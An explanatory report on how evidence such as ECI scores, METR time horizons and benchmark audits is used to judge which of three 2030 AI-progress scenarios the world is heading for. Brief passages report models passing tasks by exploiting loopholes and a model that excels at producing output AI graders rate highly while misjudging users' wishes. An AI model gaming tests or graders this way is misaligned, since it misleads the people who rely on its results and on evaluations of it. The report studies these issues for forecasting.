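# Classifying the pace of AI progress: how evidence is used to tell slow, moderate and rapid trajectories apart by 2030

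## The three scenarios and the evidence used to choose between them

Forecasters disagree about how many kinds of work artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two extremes: leaders of AI companies who predict systems at or above human level between 2026 and 2029, and sceptics such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects a modest gain in productivity at best. To make such views comparable, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting surveys, wrote three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Classifying the pace of AI progress means judging which description the world is heading for.

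The institute wrote the scenarios for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey launched in June 2025 and intended to run for at least three years. The first three waves drew on 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research. The institute also surveys members of the public and a group of superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Murphy and colleagues say they need the panel because public argument about AI seldom produces forecasts precise enough to turn out false. Without resolution criteria (rules, fixed in advance, that decide how a question came out), two forecasters with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right.

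Many LEAP questions rely on a number that will be published, such as the count of US jobs in a list of occupations. No such number exists for general AI progress, so for the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three possible states of the world and asked how a future panel would choose among them.

Researchers have since reused the descriptions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the economy under each scenario (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Without assuming a particular scenario, the median economist expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year over the five years to 2030, and by 3.3% a year if the rapid scenario comes true. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, participants forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive (Forecasting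 Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

### What the scenarios describe

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it competes with the best human minds and workers and can surpass them. Each description runs to several paragraphs and contains a dozen or so checkable statements, or clauses. Sorted by area of work, they come to this:

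| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI handles about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of 5 days or fewer | No human freelance engineer does better than AI |
| Customer service and office work | AI resolves most complaints, alongside a human team | AI can replace nearly all of a service team, if customers do not object in principle | No human does better in customer service, paralegal or administrative work |
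| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; rarely a new and workable answer to a hard problem | Autonomous laboratories with human assistants make fast advances, for example in solar cells, but no revolutions | Autonomous researchers shorten years of work to months, weeks or days, with results such as bespoke cancer cures |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy human rewriting | 100,000-word novels that a mainstream publisher would release after the usual editing | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker standard, which AI also adapts into films |
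| Music | A 3-minute song that blind listeners rate equal to a major-label release of 2025 | A 5-minute song equal to the best label releases of 2025 | An album equal to a Grammy Album of the Year |
| Assistance and management | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour; planning and booking a week's family holiday | Rearranging that holiday when plans change; running operational projects of several days, with suppliers and budgets | Negotiating book and film contracts; running a publishing house and a film studio as well as highly competent chief executives |
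| Driving | Better than in 2025, but short of level 5 | Level-5 robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are on average 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people, without help | Do more, including plumbing repairs, in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people |
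| Factory robots | Specific, repetitive precision tasks | Adapt to different tasks without extensive reprogramming | The full range of tasks that need the most dexterity and judgement |

The clauses about driving depend on the term "level 5", the top grade in the car industry's scale of automation. A level 5 vehicle can drive itself anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver can manage, with no design limits on place, weather or time of day. A robotaxi service that works only inside mapped cities does not reach level 5, regardless of how many trips it sells.

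Some clauses are much easier to test than others. An evaluator could sample freelance software jobs, sort them by how long an experienced person needs, and count how many an AI system completes. Literary judges would have to decide whether a novel reaches Pulitzer standard, and they disagree about human novels too. In the slow scenario, AI "rarely" solves difficult research problems in a new and feasible way. The institute does not put a number on "rarely", so two well-informed people could look at the same year's discoveries and disagree about whether that clause still holds.

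The distances between the columns are also uneven. From slow to moderate, the task length in the software clause increases from 8 hours to 5 working days, about five times as long, and the share of jobs rises from half to almost all. The rapid clause has no time limit, and on a strict reading a single freelancer who still outperforms AI would make it false. In driving, the step from moderate to rapid is enormous. If safety means the rate of crashes, 99.9% safer means one crash where human drivers would have a thousand. AI could easily satisfy the rapid clause for software years before it satisfies the one for cars.

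Karger and colleagues group the scenarios' content under five indicators: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. The institute expects that these may advance at different speeds, and it tells respondents to choose the scenario that fits best overall, without saying how to weight the indicators. A panelist who thinks mostly about software and one who thinks mostly about robots could therefore agree on every clause and still choose different scenarios.

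The slow scenario also needs careful reading, because it is close to what AI could already do when the institute wrote it. Murphy and colleagues describe it as progress that levels off near current capabilities, with few improvements. That description seems fair for the clauses about written and digital tasks, several of which had arguably come true by 2026. It fits the clauses about robots less well. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* gives examples of forecasters who were unsure whether robots would be able to wash household dishes by the early 2030s.

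### When a capability counts

The institute defines a capability as something that at least one existing AI system can do reliably enough and at a low enough cost. A demonstration does not qualify if it succeeds only once in twenty attempts or requires very expensive computing.

Under the cost condition, an AI system's computation may cost no more than the salary of a suitable human professional of 2025 who spends "the same amount of time" on the task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a software job takes a professional 40 hours at 60 dollars an hour. On the natural reading, the computation may cost up to 2,400 dollars. A literal reader might instead count only the hours that the AI system runs, so the limit for a system that finishes in two hours would be 120 dollars. Karger and colleagues summarise the condition as work that AI does as inexpensively as humans do today, which favours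 the higher limit. The difference could matter for systems that work fast by running many copies of a model at once, since their computation costs a great deal per hour but perhaps little per job.

What counts as reliable depends on the context, but AI must typically be at least as reliable as professionals who do the task. LEAP's original text compares AI with professionals in 2025. The version that Karger and colleagues used doesn't give a year there, so a respondent could compare AI with professionals in 2030, who may use AI and make fewer mistakes.

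The reliability condition also affects what "half" means in the slow software clause. On a strict reading, AI must complete half of all 8-hour jobs as dependably as a freelancer would. A system that fails at random on half of all jobs does not fit this reading, and it is much less useful unless the client can easily tell good results from bad. Test scores often do not distinguish the two cases.

Respondents must judge AI's capability, not its adoption, meaning how widely people and firms use it. The institute gives the reason that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep firms from applying AI to everything it can do. If engineers built a level-5 robotaxi and every government banned it from the roads, the moderate scenario's clause on driving would still hold. Wide use also does not show that a system is as reliable as a professional, because millions of people may use a system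 whose errors they have to catch and correct.

The scenarios do not generally require a system to be commercially available, so a model that a laboratory keeps to itself could count towards the rapid scenario, provided that the panelists of 2030 know enough about it to find it credible. LEAP's eighth wave also had a question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which the Forecasting Research Institute did require commercial availability. The system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The scenarios set a stricter limit on cost.

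### How the question resolves

In December 2030, the institute will ask the LEAP panel one question: "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" At the time of the first wave, the panel was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. If this mix changes significantly by 2030, or if the panel no longer exists, the institute will recruit another panel in the same proportions.

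The outcome will be a distribution of panelists' votes, not a clause-by-clause check of each scenario. The first-wave forecasters predicted what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate and rapid. This kind of prediction, a panel-share forecast, differs from a probability. If everybody knew that 60% of the panel would choose moderate, the panel-share forecast for moderate would be 60%, but the probability that moderate gets the most votes would be 100%. Murphy and colleagues themselves first wrote of a 23% "chance" of the rapid scenario. In the corrected wording, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), 23% of panelists choose it.

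Karger and colleagues asked respondents directly for the probability that each scenario would be the one an expert panel chose most often. They reminded respondents that this involves two uncertainties, how capable AI will be and how much experts will disagree when judging the same capabilities. A forecaster might predict the state of technology in 2030 almost perfectly and still misjudge the vote, for instance because panelists give robots more weight than she expected, or because their standards rise as they get used to what AI can do.

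Panelists can choose from only three scenarios, a restriction that *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticises. Since they pick the best match, a world that falls short of the slow description would presumably still count as slow, and one that goes far beyond the rapid description would count as rapid. A vote for "rapid" in 2030 would therefore not show how far AI had exceeded that description.

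### A fixed level and a changing pace

Each scenario specifies a level of AI capability at a set date, even though its name describes a speed. How fast AI must progress to reach that level depends on its current capability and the time left, both of which change from month to month.

For a quantity that grows by repeated doubling, the arithmetic is short. The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the present value, and

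required doubling time = months left ÷ log₂(target ÷ present value).

Software tasks provide an example. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the longest task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model can complete in 80% of attempts. The best value on 20 April 2026, when LEAP's eighth wave opened, was 1.5 hours. A target of 8 hours by the end of 2030 is a rough stand-in for the scenarios' software clauses, since METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. Reaching it would have taken about 2.4 doublings in the remaining 56 months, or one every 23 months. On 8 May METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That left about 1.4 doublings and almost as much time, so one doubling about every 41 months would be enough. If the best value had instead stayed at 1.5 hours until the end of 2028, it would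 have had to double every 10 months from then on to reach the target.

A forecast of the slow scenario means something different in late 2026 than it did in 2025. Once AI has met much of the slow description and is moving into the moderate one, anyone who still predicts "slow" is predicting either that progress will nearly stop or that robots and cars will lag enough to keep the overall classification at slow. Fast progress over a year or two does not determine the scenario, because AI could advance very quickly until 2027, stall, and end the decade in the moderate scenario.

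### What evidence can do

Forecasters have five main kinds of evidence about how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. The most plentiful is scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to test AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and bases *AI capabilities progress has sped up* on it. A second kind of evidence is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

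Tests on paid work come closer to the wording of the software clauses, because evaluators judge whether an AI system's results are acceptable on the kind of jobs clients pay for. The resulting rate depends heavily on the judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 8.33% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 when humans judged the work and 18.8% when an automated judge did.

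Deployment records are data on AI in real use, such as users, revenue, assisted working hours, robotaxi trips and jobs. They measure adoption, so they are only indirect evidence for choosing between the scenarios. Capability reports are statements by laboratories, evaluators, researchers or news outlets that a system did or can do something. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a list that is useful for interpreting these reports. It gives eight limitations of current systems and the evidence that would indicate progress on each.

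How much should any one observation change a forecaster's mind? The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is under one scenario than under another. Imagine that by the end of 2027 independent testers find an AI system that completes nine in ten freelance software jobs of up to five days, at a professional's cost. A forecaster might think such a finding 80% likely in a world on its way to the rapid scenario, 40% likely on the way to moderate and 10% likely on the way to slow. The likelihood ratio is then 2 for rapid against moderate and 8 for rapid against slow. To update, she multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observation under that scenario, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. All the numbers here are invented:

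| Scenario | Starting probability | Probability of the finding | If testers find it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 10% | 8% | 44% |
| Moderate | 50% | 40% | 51% | 49% |
| Rapid | 20% | 80% | 41% | 7% |

The finding doubles the probability of the rapid scenario and nearly eliminates the slow one, but the moderate scenario remains the most probable because it started with the highest probability. The last column shows that failing to find such a system is also evidence. If the date passes and competent testers have looked without finding one, the probability of the rapid scenario falls from 20% to 7% in this example.

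Impressive news may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. When the best systems already score 97% on a benchmark, one will probably reach 98% whether progress is slow, moderate or rapid, so the new record is almost no help in predicting which scenario will hold in 2030. Observations can also overlap. For example, a laboratory may announce a model and publish its benchmark scores the same day, and newspapers may report both. A forecaster who assigns a likelihood ratio of 2 to the announcement, the scores and the news coverage, then multiplies them, gets 8. But the three are closer to a single event, and the right figure may be not much above 2.

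## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Benchmark scores are plentiful because laboratories publish them with almost every new model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition in which a benchmark combines tasks with a metric for comparing models. An evaluator gives the model each task through a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test. A program, a person or another AI model grades the results. On most benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

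Even a carefully run test has a margin of error, because the number of tasks is limited. The current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems, has 43. A model that could solve half of all problems of that kind would typically score between 35% and 65% on 43 of them.

### Why a single benchmark misjudges the pace

A larger problem for measuring pace is that benchmark scores don't rise in proportion to ability. While a model is too weak for nearly all the tasks, it can improve a great deal and still score close to zero. Once its ability reaches the difficulty of most tasks, the score climbs quickly. It then flattens near the maximum, when only a few very hard or faulty tasks are left. Steady gains in ability therefore look slow, then fast, then slow again.

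A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark is likely to cover the whole period from 2023 to 2030. A forecaster can switch to a newer, harder benchmark, but can't tell from the scores alone how 30% on the new test compares with 90% on the old one.

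### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. They assume that a score depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

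Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of the tasks varies. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A steep slope means most tasks are about equally hard, so a small increase in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.21 for the puzzles of ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems. Putting those values into the formula gives roughly these expected scores:

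| Model's ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 23% |
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 95% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

Each row is ten points above the last, but ARC-AGI scores rise by about 21, 47, 23 and 4 percentage points over those steps. Someone who watched only the ARC-AGI column would report a sudden breakthrough between 140 and 150 and a plateau after 160.

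A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that come closest to reproducing all the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. That is enough because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose, with invented scores, that two models with ECI values of 150 and 160 get 20% and 70% on a new benchmark. Only one curve of this form passes through both points, and it has a difficulty of about 156 and a slope of about 0.22. A later model that gets 90% on the new benchmark would therefore have an ECI of about 166, even if it was never tested on any of the other benchmarks used for the older models.

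The ECI calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so the index's steady rise over time is a finding, not an assumption of the method.

The scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so Epoch AI has to choose the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between them. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 165 is not 10% better than one at 150. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

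A gain from 150 to 160 on the ECI is as large as one from 130 to 140 only if the logistic formula is right. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ in this respect and objects that the size of its intervals depends on modelling assumptions. The objection seems correct, and it applies to every claim that progress on the index is "linear" or "accelerating". It matters less for comparisons over a few months between models tested on many of the same benchmarks.

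A single number also hides differences between kinds of skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. In 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead on abstract puzzles but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead, by 65% to 57.2%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

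### The series, and the change of pace in 2024

These are some of the models that held the record, with their 90% intervals, from the series that Epoch AI published in the late summer of 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
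| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026 with a score of 167, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models by mid-November. Earlier that month, Epoch AI had switched to a Bayesian version of the method. This version gives better-founded intervals, but scores from before and after the switch are not strictly comparable.

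The intervals are wide compared with a few months of progress. Fable 5's interval spans more than six points, equivalent to nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

Several analyses found that the index began to rise faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of record-setting models and estimated from the data that the lines meet in April 2024. The second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first. On today's scale, the slopes are about 8 and 16 points a year. Epoch AI later reported about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 after it.

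There are three reasons for caution about the break. Ho and colleagues tested their detector on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Their historical result also fell just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detection. Finally, the early part of the series is poorly measured. The interval around GPT-4's score is nine points wide, and if the true score is near the lower end, progress before 2024 was faster than it looks and the acceleration was smaller.

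Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. These three metrics are not fully independent, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. METR's tasks are more separate, and Epoch AI estimates that progress on them accelerated by 40%, with a break in the trend in October 2024. It is likely that progress sped up in 2024, but much less certain that its pace nearly doubled.

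Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, probably caused the speed-up. In Epoch AI's analysis, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the best models without reasoning by only 6. If the speed-up came from a switch to a new kind of model, a straight line is a better guide to the following years than a curve that keeps getting steeper.

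Progress in 2026 matched or slightly exceeded the trend among earlier reasoning models. A straight line through the nine reasoning models that set records from September 2024 to December 2025 rises by 13 points a year. Extended into 2026, the line reaches about 161 at the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 162.5, and about 164 at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. Fable 5's interval includes the value on the line, and Astra's three extra points are equivalent to about three months of progress. That is too little to establish a second acceleration, but it clearly does not look like a slowdown.

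Estimates of progress may differ when they include unreleased models. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 included such models and used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled. Unreleased models could count in 2030, but outsiders can't check their scores as they can for released models.

Scores on other combined indices can be hard to compare over time because the tests change. The best score on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was 53 on 7 September 2026, when the firm moved to version 4.3. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later reported 65 for Fable 5.2, but the index was on version 5.0.1 by late November. Some of the twelve-point difference may come from the change of test, so the two scores can't be used to calculate a rate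 of progress.

### How long hard benchmarks have lasted

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the problems, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as Latent Space reported, and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

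ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, remained difficult for AI systems a little longer. When the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025, publicly available reasoning systems scored below 10%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 95% and Fable 5.1 had reached 90%, according to a comparison by Journal du Net.

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a model must work out the goal and rules of small game-like environments by acting in them, without instructions. People can solve all the environments. The foundation's own reports give scores of 0.5% for the best model at release (Opus 4.6), 30.16% for Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, all with comparable software.

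Astra's score is about 125 times that of Opus 4.6. On the ECI, the two models are 12 points apart, a gap that would take about ten months at a rate of 14 points a year but took seven. Both measures show rapid progress, but the ratio makes it look explosive mostly because the scores started so close to zero. For the same reason, a forecaster in March 2026 would have been wrong to treat a score of 0.5% as evidence that this kind of learning was many years away.

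### Errors in the tests themselves

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath that corrected errors in 42% of problems (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The earlier score of 5% and the later score of 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test, but errors on that scale cannot explain a gain of more than 90 percentage points.

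Faulty test items distort capability estimates most when scores are near 100%. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 97%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, moving from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.2 ECI points, but moving from 97% to 98% corresponds to a gain of 2. Small defects can therefore make the best models look closer together than they are. Epoch AI's current method partly addresses this by including a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, since scores like Astra's on Tier 4 do not count towards the four.

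Some problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, have tests that reject correct solutions. In an audit published in February 2026 and described on Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. It found such tests in at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A good programmer, human or AI, could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points despite solving every problem correctly.

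The other defect was contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions are in a model's training data. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems. The two defects push scores in opposite directions, but they can also combine. A model that has memorized the original solution may pass a test that would reject a different but equally correct one. A high score could then reflect memorization rather than skill. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed.

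Developers can also raise scores without any leak, by training models for the kind of task a benchmark contains. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. It also warns that laboratories may publish only the scores that make their models look good. To reduce this effect, it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

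### The same model, two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the higher figure. MindStudio, a software company, considers it reasonable to test a model with the features it has in actual products, but notes that OpenAI's chart compares the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

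The 99.9% score is better evidence of capability, if the cost is acceptable, because the harness is part of the AI system. For measuring pace, 62.7% is the better figure because the earlier models were tested in a similar way. Subtracting Opus 5's 30.16% from 99.9% would attribute gains from the improved harness to six weeks of progress in the model.

Comparisons between companies have similar weaknesses. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which another model stepped in. Fable's average over all 122 tasks could vary by up to 7.4 points depending on how it would have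 done on those nine, which is more than the claimed lead.

### Tasks that a program can grade

Most benchmarks consist of tasks with a clear and easily checked result, such as a number or a program that passes its tests. Ho and colleagues say that their selection of benchmarks is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. The ECI also leaves out benchmarks that rank models by people's preferences, because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

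This bias could affect the measured pace as well as the level. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeded. This works best on tasks where a computer can check the result, which are also the easiest tasks to turn into benchmarks. Some of the acceleration of 2024 may therefore be specific to these tasks.

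Experience with GPT-6.2 Astra fits that suspicion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly. Most of the feedback he collected was negative. Such reactions are weak evidence, but Epoch AI's own test is consistent with them. Its staff gave six models real tasks from their work, and none of the models, including the two with the highest ECI values, met the standard they would expect of an employee.

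Some benchmarks do test skills that are less convenient to measure. EBR-bench uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves through repeated attempts, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July 2026 that models struggled with it. Because ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so quickly, this result is better evidence of AI's abilities in mid-2026 than of its likely abilities in 2030.

### From benchmark trends to the scenarios' clauses

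Benchmark trends are most useful for testing whether progress has stalled. For digital work, another year with a gain of 14 or more ECI points is considerably less likely if progress is heading for the slow scenario than if it is heading for the moderate or rapid one. The trend is much less useful for distinguishing moderate from rapid progress, because nobody knows how many ECI points separate the two scenarios.

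At 14 points a year, the best model's score would rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 228 at the end of 2030. That gain is three times the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but no one has established what a model at 228 could do. It might complete every five-day freelance software job, or it might solve extraordinary mathematical problems and still need a person to check whether it had understood what a client wanted.

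When a benchmark is used to judge an individual clause in a trajectory's description, how closely the test matches the clause's wording matters more than how high the score is. Coding benchmarks are relevant to the clauses about software, but Epoch AI considers even the tasks in "economic value" benchmarks too self-contained to indicate full automation. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not account for price or speed, so a record score may come from a system that costs more than the professional it is supposed to match.

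The clauses about novels, songs and films need human judges. Epoch AI found in December 2026 that US adults recognised images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to guessing. This is evidence that people can't tell the images from human work, but it doesn't show whether any of them would win a prize. A rise in the ECI provides almost no evidence about driving, dishwashing or plumbing.

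## The length of task that AI can complete

The scenarios describe software jobs by how many hours or days they take an experienced person. METR's time horizon uses the same unit, so it matches these descriptions more closely than a benchmark percentage or an ECI score does. However, it covers a narrow range of work, and by mid-2026 METR could no longer measure the best models very precisely.

### How METR measures a time horizon

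METR has a collection of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and named it Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks under generally the same instructions as the AI system. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.
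2. METR runs the model in a harness, six times on each task.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a loophole. METR normally counts these runs as failures.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

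The curve has the same logistic form as the one behind the ECI, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by e^β.

Task length is a useful measure of AI progress only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. The suggested reason is that AI systems fail more often at stringing many actions together than at carrying out any single step.

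A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI system works. The system is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them.

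### What the two horizons imply about reliability

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values are enough to recover the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β × log₂(289 ÷ 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. That gives 3.42β = 1.39, and β is about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.5, which is a gentle decline:

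| Time a human needs | Implied success rate of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The same calculation puts the 95% horizon at about 2 minutes. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 2.94. Dividing this by 0.41 places the 95% horizon 7.3 doublings below the 50% horizon.

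The 2-minute figure is only a rough estimate. At a 95% success rate there are few failures, and if one short task in forty is broken, broken tasks account for half of them. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result a great deal. The curve also has only two adjustable parameters, so the model's results on tasks of several hours affect its predicted success rate on two-minute tasks.

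There is direct evidence that METR's curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Yet METR's curve shows Opus 4.5's success rate falling from about 94% on 3-minute tasks to 79% on 30-minute tasks.

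### "Half" and "almost all"

In the slow scenario, AI can complete half of all 8-hour freelance jobs, which corresponds roughly to a 50% horizon of 8 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. AI had therefore probably passed 8 hours on METR's tasks by early 2026, though the interval extends below 8 hours.

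On the stricter reading, AI must complete half of the jobs dependably, so a 50% horizon is not enough. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was therefore dependable on about a third of them, which is less than the required half.

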